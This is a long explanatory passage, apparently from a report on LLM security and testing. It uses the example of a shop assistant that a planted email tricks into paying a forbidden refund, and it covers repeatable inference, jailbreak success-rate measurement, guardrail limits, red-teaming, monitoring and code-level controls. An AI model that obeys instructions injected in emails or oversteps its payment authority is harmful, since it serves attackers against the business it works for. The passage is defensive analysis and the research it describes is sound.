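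For matrix multiplication, the lab chose one way to divide the work and used it for every batch. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but it was only about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention is harder because its sums grow with the length of the text. Standard software splits them into as many equal pieces as it needs to keep the chip busy, so a sum of 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The lab fixed the size of the pieces, so a sum of 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and rounding happens in the same places.

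In the lab's speed test, one GPU generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model. This took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. A better attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than usual. The lab had put little effort into optimisation, so later versions could be faster.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown in SGLang, which has adopted such kernels. Its repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, depending on the workload. They also found that the lab's matrix kernel reached a peak speed 63% below the standard library's, a much larger loss than the 20% the lab itself reported. The difference is presumably due to the hardware and matrix sizes, so a provider would have to measure the slowdown on its own machines.

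One customer's request for a repeatable answer can also slow down other customers' requests, because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. In one test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests at once produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the total fell to 415.

### Checking and rolling back

Gond and colleagues avoid most of this cost by letting the server work in its usual way and correcting the result afterwards. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, their system, LLM-42, works as follows:

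1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, in a batch with other requests.
2. The same model processes those tokens again in a block of fixed size, which the server fills with dummy tokens if necessary.
3. If both passes chose the same tokens, the server releases them to the user.
4. If they disagree, the server keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, takes the second pass's choice at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

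The second pass is repeatable because most GPU kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same size. It is also fast, because the model can process the whole block at once. The server must replace the intermediate values it saved during the first pass. Otherwise a rounding difference too small to change this block could still change a later one. Every check produces at least one new token, so the process always moves forward.

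Larger blocks require more recomputation, because one disagreement invalidates every token after it. The server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with blocks of 32 tokens and 46% with blocks of 256. But small blocks use the GPU inefficiently, so Gond and colleagues check small blocks from several requests together.

In the test with one repeatable request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When 2% of requests in a busier test needed repeatable answers, the median request took 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds for ordinary serving and 4.64 seconds for SGLang's repeatable mode. These tests used a single model with 8 billion parameters. The prototype also briefly stalls every request during a check, and it cannot reuse saved calculations between the turns of a conversation. The second limitation would add a lot of computation for an agent, because it sends its whole history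 back to the model at every step.

Gond and colleagues expect that only a small share of requests will need repeatability, such as those for audits and tests. Incidents are an exception. The shop doesn't know when an email arrives whether it will later want to investigate it, so to be able to replay any email, it would have to request repeatability for all of them. LLM-42 can do this, and when every request was repeatable, it was still faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in most of the bulk-processing tests.

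### Agreement between types of GPU

Both approaches can still give different text on a different type of GPU, which is a problem if an investigator's machine differs from the provider's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (September 2026) presents ReproFuse, a method for this case. It replaces the matrix kernels with ones that convert the 16-bit weights to 32 bits as they load and then add in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. It also avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between generations and is not publicly documented.

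The researchers ran three models on four sets of questions, using greedy decoding on three types of Nvidia GPU. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of the answers in each of the 12 combinations of model and question set differed between at least two of the GPU types. LayerCast, an earlier method that does all the arithmetic in 32 bits, reduced this to at most 0.51%. ReproFuse reduced it to zero in 11 combinations and to 0.08% in the other. The 0.08% was a single answer in which two tokens tied exactly, and a difference in the attention kernel made one GPU break the tie differently. The final answer to the question was still the same on all three GPUs.

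More precise arithmetic makes repeated runs more likely to agree, but only identical arithmetic guarantees it. In these tests, the gap between the top two scores was below 0.1 for about 1% of tokens and below 0.001 for about 0.01%. Making the arithmetic ten times as precise therefore prevents about nine in ten of the changes in token choice, but some near ties always remain.

| Method | What may change without changing the text | Measured cost |
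|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | Batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | Batch size | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| LLM-42, one repeatable request in 11 | Batch size, for requests that ask for it | 911 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| ReproFuse | Batch size and GPU type, apart from rare ties | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

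The figure for ReproFuse is a speed-up over an already slow method, so it does not show how much slower ReproFuse is than ordinary serving.

### Tests, investigations and checks on the provider

Repeatability is most useful for tests where the output should stay the same. If the provider installs a new version of its serving software, it can rerun a thousand old requests and compare the texts exactly. A single difference shows that the update affected the model's output, though not whether the output got worse. Exact comparison is less informative when the shop adds a sentence to the assistant's instructions, because the new context will change many replies anyway. One rerun would show for certain whether the assistant still obeys Tuesday's attack email under the new instructions, but not how it would respond to the same attack in different words.

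Repeatability would also help the shop find out why the assistant paid the refund. An investigator could delete the email's lines one at a time and run each version once to see whether the assistant still pays. The results would still need careful interpretation, because the assistant can be sensitive to trivial changes in wording and might stop paying when the investigator deletes a harmless greeting.

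Repeatable inference would allow much stricter checks on the provider. Token-DiFR, the shared-seed method, has to tolerate rounding differences between honest copies of the model, which can hide small deviations. If those copies always agreed exactly, a single wrong token would raise an alarm. An attacker who hides stolen weights in the choice of words would also have no permitted variation to exploit in any reply the verifier checked. The verifier would still need a copy of the model, the seed and either the same kind of hardware or kernels that give identical results across hardware.

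### What a replay needs

A repeatable model can reproduce an incident only if the shop and its provider have recorded everything that affected it:

- the exact model weights, the serving software and its settings, and the type and number of GPUs
- the temperature, any other sampling settings, and the seed
- the full context of every model call, in the form in which the model received it
- the descriptions of the available tools, every command the assistant issued, and every result, including errors and timeouts
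- anything the surrounding software added, such as the time, a random identifier or notes from an earlier conversation

Besides the email and the shop's instructions, the context often includes text that software adds. For example, the template that formats requests for Llama 3.2 automatically inserts the current date into the instructions, so tests in the ReproFuse paper that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

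Much of the same record is useful even without a replay. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed commands may be an early warning. But such a log contains every address the assistant has looked up, so the shop must protect it as carefully as the order database.

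Even a complete log has limits when the model is an agent. To replay Tuesday's incident, an investigator can run the model again and supply the recorded result each time it looks something up. This works as long as the model issues the same commands as before. But if the investigator adds a new instruction to test whether it would have prevented the refund, the model may check the returns record, which it never did on Tuesday, and the log will contain no result to supply. The live database is no substitute, because the order may have changed since then and now shows a refund. The investigator would need a copy of the shop's systems as they were on Tuesday, and that copy should not be able to make real payments.

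### A repeatable assistant can still obey an attacker

With repeatable inference, an attacker would gain nothing by sending the same email again in the same context. But changing a comma gives the attacker another chance. Suppose one in a thousand slightly different versions of an email makes the assistant issue a forbidden refund. If the versions behave independently, an attacker who sends a thousand of them has a 63% chance of success, the same as from sending a thousand identical emails to an assistant that fails at random one time in a thousand.

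After the first success, the attacker is better off with the repeatable assistant. A hundred copies of an email that works one time in a thousand produce 0.1 refunds on average, while a hundred copies of one that always works produce a hundred, unless the shop notices. In practice, the context includes a different order or customer name each time, so the assistant may sometimes respond differently. But an attacker who can run the same model at home can look for wording that works with many orders before sending anything. Repeatability also helps attackers exploit invented package names, because it gives every developer the same wrong answer.

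David C's argument explains why the assistant is vulnerable. His title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. If the shop's website pastes whatever a visitor types in a search box into a database command, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database will carry it out. Programmers can prevent this by using a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

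Language models have no such separation. The shop's instructions and the customer's email go into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to prioritize the shop's instructions. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but writes that they try to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone gets to use its authority for them, such as the authority to issue refunds, when they don't have that authority themselves.

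He argues from how current models work and concludes cautiously that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. His argument does not depend on random draws or rounding, so repeatability does not remove the weakness. He mainly recommends using ordinary, deterministic software outside the model to restrict what the system can do. Determinism therefore matters more for security in the program that pays the refund than in the model that reads the email.

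### Vassilev's theorem

A proof from NIST appears to make an even stronger claim, that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, adapts a 1931 result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain strength leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's 2025 preprint contains the full proofs for guardrails.

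The main theorem assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids infinitely many of these prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt. A guardrail is a "checker", a program that accepts a statement and a proposed proof only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. According to the theorem, for every checker there is a true statement that it can never verify.

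The proof uses a later version of Gödel's argument by Gregory Chaitin. It concerns the following statement about a forbidden prompt x and a large number n:

"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
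2. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt x, and outputs that x.
3. This search program is short. It needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output x, although the checker had just verified that no program under a million bits can. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the checker cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

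The proof does not use the model's probabilities, its sampling or even its replies, so it applies equally to a perfectly repeatable model. In its June 2026 announcement, NIST attributed the problem to the richness of human language, which gives attackers practically unlimited ways to disguise a request.

The proof seems sound as a result about program length, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without verifying it. The proof also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so it is about prompts that do not get through. A guardrail that rejects every prompt would be useless, but it is a counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion because no prompt would evade it.

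The analogy with Gödel holds only in part. Adding a rule to prove a missing truth leaves other truths unproved, much as blocking one attack often leaves another that works. But a guardrail does not need the completeness that mathematicians want, because it can refuse whatever it cannot establish as safe. If the shop's payment program issues a refund only when the warehouse has recorded a return, it never has to decide whether an email is an attack. When the program cannot confirm a return, an honest customer may have to wait, but the program does not issue a forbidden refund.

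Real systems also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case, but a table could in principle list the correct verdict for each prompt, so there is no Gödel-style barrier to classifying them. The table would be impossibly large, however, and Vassilev points out that no organisation could test all the prompts that fit in a modern model's context.

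Vassilev's discussion of ambiguity is better evidence for his practical conclusion. One of his examples is a request to show how people break the encryption systems used by banks. The sender could be a historian, a student or a criminal, and the words alone do not show which. Attackers can add to the uncertainty with role play, poetry, extreme politeness or pictures made of punctuation marks. Even without a theorem, this ambiguity and the long record of successful attacks make it unlikely that a fixed filter based on the meaning of prompts will catch every attack.

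He recommends that testers continually look for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails to block them, and that the organisation prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it. For the shop, preparing for a successful attack might mean setting a daily limit on refunds and having a way to switch the assistant to read-only access within minutes.

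### The case against determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues object to repeatable inference itself. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers, and that forcing it to give one answer hides both its abilities and its dangers. For example, greedy decoding may follow a line of reasoning that ends in a mistake, while sampling would show that the model can also solve the problem. Likewise, if the most probable reply to a harmful request is a refusal, a test that uses greedy decoding records no risk, even if sampling would produce a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts.

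They compare the attack success rate under greedy decoding with the chance that at least one of eight sampled replies is harmful. The table shows results for three of the seven models.

| Model | Greedy decoding | At least one of eight samples | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 |

On these figures, greedy decoding misses the largest share of the risk in the models that look safest under it. However, the pattern comes from "our simulations", according to the paper's caption, so the numbers are better read as an illustration than as measurements of real models. The comparison also changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts. An attacker gets eight chances with sampling and one with greedy decoding, so some of the difference would appear even if a single sample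 were no more dangerous than the greedy reply. The result for a single sample would show how much of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

The underlying point about testing is still correct, as the extraction tests on the Enron emails showed with real data. It is a reason not to test a sampled system with greedy decoding, but it does not count against repeatable inference, which also works with sampling. Joshi and colleagues list the absence of sampling among the requirements for bitwise determinism, but LLM-42 and SGLang can reproduce a sampled reply from its seed. A tester could run an email with 1,000 different seeds, find the three that lead to a forbidden refund, and replay each one exactly.

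The shop can therefore choose how to serve its model separately from how to test it. It could use greedy decoding for customers and still test thousands of rewordings of each attack. It could also sample replies for customers and keep the seeds for investigations. Joshi and colleagues identify one real disadvantage of repeatable serving, that an attack becomes reliable once someone has found it.

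### A defence that needs noise

Some defences depend on randomness, such as randomised smoothing, which was developed mainly for image classifiers. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the result. A small change to the image then has little effect on the label counts, and defenders can calculate how large a change the result is guaranteed to withstand.

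A version for text can keep a random selection of words instead of adding noise. Suppose the shop has a filter that checks 100-word emails for attacks. It makes many copies of each email, keeps ten randomly chosen words in each copy, and classifies every copy as an attack or as harmless. If an attacker replaces one word of an email, that word appears in only 10% of the possible copies. The other 90% are unchanged, so the share of copies classified as attacks can fall by at most ten percentage points. If it was 65%, it stays at 55% or more, and the filter still catches the email. If the attacker replaces two words, up to 19.1% of copies may change. The share could then fall to 45.9%, so the filter is no longer guaranteed to catch the email.

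The filter can examine only a sample of the possible copies, so it needs a margin for sampling error. It must also recognise an attack from ten scattered words, which is difficult. Keeping more words would make the filter more accurate but weaken the guarantee, because each changed word would appear in more copies. The guarantee also covers only small changes. If an attacker replaces 20 of the 100 words with a hidden instruction, about 90% of the copies contain at least one of the new words. The method can make it harder to disguise a known attack by changing a word or two, but it does not give the model a boundary between instructions and data.

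This kind of defence is compatible with repeatable inference as long as the attacker cannot predict the random choices. If the filter always kept the same words, an attacker who knew which ones could put the instruction in the others. The shop should therefore draw a fresh, secret seed for each email. It can store the seed in the log so that an investigator can repeat the filter's decision exactly.

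## Testing with statistics before and after release

A conventional software test either passes or fails. When a model's output varies, a more useful result is "the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence". The AI Alliance warns in its guide that testing models well takes more knowledge of probability than software developers typically need, but the most important calculation is short.

### What a clean test supports

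Suppose the shop tests its assistant on n random emails of the kind it expects to receive, and the assistant breaks no rule. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean result unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

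r ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, the assistant would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, which would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

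| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures this rate would cause in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 1 |

The first row also applies to confirming a fix. If an attack email led to a refund in one run out of ten before the fix, the shop needs 29 reruns of that email without a refund to show that the rate has fallen.

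A longer test can tolerate a few failures. One failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, also supports a rate below 1%, but the tester has to choose the length beforehand. If the true rate were 1% and the shop repeated its 300-email test until the assistant passed, there would be an even chance of a pass within 14 tests.

### More emails or more repeats

The n in the rule of three counts independent trials, and ten runs of one email are not ten independent trials of how the assistant handles the shop's email overall. Suppose the shop does 1,000 runs and the assistant's average failure rate is 1%. The table shows the chance that the assistant has no failures. In the middle column, the failure rate varies by email according to a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, so the assistant almost never fails on most emails but fails often on a few.

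| How the shop spends 1,000 runs | One email in 100 always fails | Failure rates vary (Beta) | Every email fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 emails, once each | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 100 emails, 10 times each | 36.6% | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| 10 emails, 100 times each | 90.4% | 8.6% | 0.004% |

If a shop tested 100 emails in 1,000 runs and applied the rule of three to the runs, it would claim a rate below 0.3%. But an assistant with a rate of 1% could have more than a one in three chance of passing that test. The safe choice is to count emails instead of runs. If all 100 emails pass, the shop can claim a rate below 3%, however many times it ran each one.

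Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for this trade-off. With N prompts and R runs of each, the variance of the measured rate is

(B + W / R) / N

B measures how much the failure probability differs between prompts, and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only W's contribution, while adding more prompts reduces the contributions of both.

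In one study, 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two instructions. Averaged over the models, about 80% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repeating them added little. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating all the runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

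These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and rare security failures may behave differently. The best number of repeats is

R = √((W / B) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a run))

On the programming problems, W / B was about 0.28. If a new problem cost ten times as much as a run, one or two runs of each problem would be best. In the Beta example above, W / B is 10, so at the same costs ten runs of each would be best. Repeats are therefore more useful when failures are rare and occur by chance across many emails. To find out whether its failures follow this pattern, the shop needs a small pilot with two or three runs per email.

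Repeating every test question by default is usually wasteful. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that first added questions and then varied their wording. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. With 1,100 outputs per model, their confidence intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

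### Stopping early

Ordinary statistical tests lose their guarantee if the tester keeps checking the result and stops when it looks convincing, because chance alone will eventually produce a convincing result. This is a problem in practice, since a tester who sees three forbidden refunds in the first ten of 300 emails will want to stop there.

Some newer tests allow this kind of checking. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets against a claim, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Large winnings are then evidence that the claim is false. Suppose the shop claims that the failure rate is at most 1%. A tester stakes £1 and multiplies the stake after each run by the run's probability under a 10% failure rate, divided by its probability under a 1% rate:

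- After a failure, the stake grows by a factor of 0.10 / 0.01 = 10.
- After a clean run, it shrinks by a factor of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91.

If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, no matter how often the tester checks the results. Two failures within the first 18 runs are enough to bring the stake to £20 and let the tester reject the claim.

The tester can also bet against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more, by comparing it with a rate of 0.1%. Each clean run then multiplies the stake by about 1.009, so it takes 332 clean runs to reach £20. That is 33 more than a test of fixed length needs, but the tester can stop or continue at any time. A failure divides the stake by ten, and it takes about 255 more clean runs to recover the loss.

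*CELEUS* (2026) uses the same principle to stop a test once the estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) also lets the tester choose each new case after seeing the earlier results. In one experiment, an automated tester examined a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. The tester learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. Some of the paper's experiments needed as few as 20 observations to reach a conclusion.

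### Failures too rare to observe

Three million trials are too many for a shop to run, so researchers try to estimate rare failures from smaller tests. SABER uses the results of a hundred attempts to predict those of a thousand on the same prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from tested prompts to ones that nobody has tried yet.

The method first estimates each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, even when it is far too small to show up in an ordinary test. It then measures how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the set of prompts grows. As a simplified example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1% each have a probability of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1% at least one in 100,000. If the probability keeps rising tenfold each time the share of prompts shrinks tenfold, the worst 0.001% each have a probability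 of at least one in 1,000, and a service that receives 100,000 prompts should expect about one such prompt.

When the researchers used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. If the forecast were 1%, the true risk would therefore usually be between 0.1% and 10%. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a serious problem from a negligible one, but they are a poor basis for promising a particular rate.

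*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examines how likely a service is to receive at least one dangerous prompt. The repeated-trials formula gives the shop a 95% chance of receiving a dangerous email within 30 days if one email in 10,000 is dangerous and 1,000 arrive each day. Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so the curve they extend would not account for a new kind of attack.

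### Testing without a right answer

Many emails have no single correct reply for the tester to compare the output with. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether outputs relate to each other as they should when the input changes. If the shop changes the customer's name or deletes the greeting, the refund decision should stay the same. If it raises the price on an order, the refund should not fall.

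Comparing a single reply from each version is not enough when the assistant's replies vary, because the decision might have changed by chance. Suppose the assistant pays in 10 of 200 runs with one wording and 24 of 200 with the other. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear only about 1% of the time, so the wording probably matters. A gap between 10 and 14 could easily arise by chance.

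The noninterference check, which compares Ben's replies under two different addresses for Ana, is a metamorphic test. Metamorphic tests can miss an assistant that is consistently wrong. For example, an assistant that pays every customer who asks satisfies the rule about names.

### When the grader is wrong

Testers also need a way to decide whether each reply broke a rule. A program can check refunds by comparing the payment record with the returns record. To grade text, testers often use another language model, and its errors change what they can conclude from the test.

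If the grader catches only half of all failures, the measured failure rate will be half the true rate, so 300 clean verdicts support a true failure rate below 2% instead of 1%. False alarms make the measured rate too high. If the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of harmless replies, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flags will be wrong.

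*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. To check the grader on rare failures, the shop would also have to add known failures to the sample. If one reply in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 1,000 contains about one such reply, which is too few to estimate how often the grader misses them.

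In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues studied how random attack generation and unreliable graders distort attack success rates. They tested four automated jailbreak methods on five open models and graded the results with two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Randomness in the grader can have a much larger effect than the earlier comparison of one check with ten suggested. With the Crescendo method, the grader labelled 86% of attacks harmful in all ten checks when its temperature was 0, and 32% when it was 1. The paper's introduction describes this as inflation of the ordinary single-check rate, but the reported result is a fall in the ten-check rate.

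Attack generation also distorted the results. Many of these methods try variations of a prompt until the grader judges one harmful, so a single lucky verdict can put a weak attack into the test set. When the researchers kept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts, the success rate in later ten-check tests rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Two papers can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack method if they use different acceptance rules.

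The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about how many prompts it used. One passage refers to ten prompts, but the formula for the confidence intervals uses 1,000. With five random seeds, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if there were 50 results, or 1.4 if there were 5,000. The models were also open ones with fairly limited safety training. Setting a grader's temperature to 0 makes it consistent, but it may still give the same wrong verdict every time. Monteuuis and colleagues cite work by Schwinn and colleagues in which model graders did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, when judging adversarial attacks.

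### Attackers choose their emails

Even with a perfect grader, these bounds apply only to the kind of input the tester sampled. An attacker chooses emails deliberately. The assistant could handle three million ordinary emails without a failure and still pay out every time it reads a particular sentence that none of them contained.

The usual reply is adaptive red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to break the system and change their approach after each failure. Programs can also search for the wording that makes a forbidden action most likely. Such testing is much better than using a fixed list of old attacks, as CAISI's experiment with newly developed attacks suggests.

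Finding a weakness proves that it exists, but a tester's failure to find one is mainly evidence about the tester. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues therefore test the claim that a system has no weak spot separately from the claim that a particular tester will find one. Evidence against the second claim means only that the system has passed that tester's audit. In their experiments, testers with a fixed plan often passed systems that did have a weak spot. The researchers prove that passing the audit would show that the system has no weak spot if the tester were certain to find any that existed, given enough time.

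Their definition of a weak spot is also too coarse for many attacks. In the experiments, a weak spot had to cover at least 5% of inputs, but a hidden instruction may work in only a tiny share of all possible emails. Even a thorough search for weak spots of that size could miss it.

The shop can still apply the rule of three to red-teaming if it counts attackers instead of emails. If 30 independent testers each spend a week on the assistant and none succeeds, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of similar testers would succeed in a week. A real attacker may have more skill, more time or a method that did not exist during the test, so Vassilev recommends searching for new attacks continually. The shop would do best to report the amount and kind of effort that the system withstood, since no number of failed attacks establishes a limit on the failure rate for the worst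 possible email.

### Watching for changes after release

Testing also has to continue after release because real use differs from the test and the provider may change the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, gives non-determinism as one reason for repeated testing. The report found no trusted standards for such monitoring and lists detecting gradual change, or drift, among the open problems. One workshop participant called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

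The shop could send the same test emails, or probes, every day to a copy of the assistant that cannot make payments. Suppose one attack email normally succeeds in 2% of runs. The shop sends it 100 times a day and raises an alarm if it succeeds six or more times that day. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once every 65 days. If an update triples the success rate to 6%, the alarm has a 56% chance of going off on the first day and a 91% chance of going off within three days.

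Change-detection methods keep a running score, so several slightly bad days can add up to an alarm, whereas a daily threshold ignores evidence from earlier days. In the betting version that Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use, the tester splits the stake among many possible starting points for the change. Clean runs before the change do not reduce the bets on the right starting point, which then grow quickly.

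A security team may also want to detect changes that it hasn't defined as failures. It could save 100 replies to a probe from before a suspected update and collect 100 afterwards, then compare their average length or the share that begins with an order lookup. It would then split all 200 replies at random into two groups of 100, measure the difference between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If only ten of the random splits give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The saved replies should come from both busy and quiet hours, or the test may detect a change in server load instead of an update. Checking many features also creates false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, at least one will raise an alarm 64% of the time even if nothing has changed.

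These tests need enough data to distinguish a change from ordinary variation, which was part of Anthropic's difficulty with its three faults in 2025. If the provider returns token probabilities, the shop can also track those, since they can shift noticeably before any reply changes.

After the model changes, the old test results no longer support a claim about the current system. The shop's 300 clean trials tested a different model, so the shop has to start counting again. If the provider updates the model every month, showing that it fails at most once in a million trials would require about three million new trials a month. A payment program that the shop runs itself would not need this monthly retesting.

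Monitoring can also cover a single run while the agent is still working. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises a method by Sadhuka and colleagues in which a second model scores the work after each step. An alarm goes off once the scores are, for example, 20 times as likely for a failing run as for a successful one. In theory, this threshold flags at most 5% of successful runs. The limit is less certain in practice because the software must estimate those likelihoods from past runs. With 1,000 emails a day, the shop might still have to review up to 50 false alarms. An attacker may also cause a failure that looks unlike past ones.

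### NIST's guidance and the EU AI Act

NIST published several documents on AI evaluation in 2026, all of them voluntary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The shop's results on 100 test emails can be a precise measure of accuracy on those emails but a much less precise estimate of accuracy on next month's. NIST recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are measuring, and shows how a statistical model can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one example, models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, but answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other.

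A draft companion document on running benchmarks appeared in January, with comments due by 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces the draft and says that guidance on other types of evaluation will follow. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a draft of a more general method for planning tests, with comments due by 6 October.

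This guidance covers capability better than security. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, building on NIST's January draft, advises evaluators to balance the number of test items and trials against their budget. But its document excludes red-teaming, most issues specific to agents, and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. The shop would need all three to estimate how often an attacker can get a refund.

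The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Article 12 requires that these systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and substantial modifications and to support monitoring after release. Article 15 requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the systems must resist attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate, a confidence level or a number of trials.

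These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An assistant that answers emails about parcels would probably not count as high-risk. For systems that do, "consistent performance" seems hard to demonstrate without repeated trials, and a developer who reports a failure rate will have to say which inputs it covers.

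## Fixed controls around a variable model

Each test result for the shop's assistant applies only to the model version and mix of emails tested. The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting the assistant request refunds but leaving ordinary code to decide whether to pay them. If that code never pays more than the order price, the shop does not need to know how often the assistant requests too much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for this approach in general, on the grounds that defences inside the model are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers.

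A guarantee of this kind means that the action the code takes obeys the rule, whatever the model writes and whatever the shop's records contain. By contrast, 300 clean trials only let the shop say that the model has a probability below 1% of writing something forbidden on emails like those tested. The guarantee contains no probability, so sampling, rounding and server load do not affect it. It still holds if an attacker makes a bad request more likely or a model update changes the odds, because the code has to handle every possible request. Much as with a reference monitor, the guarantee requires that the code is correct and that the assistant has no other way to make a payment.

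### Two refund rules

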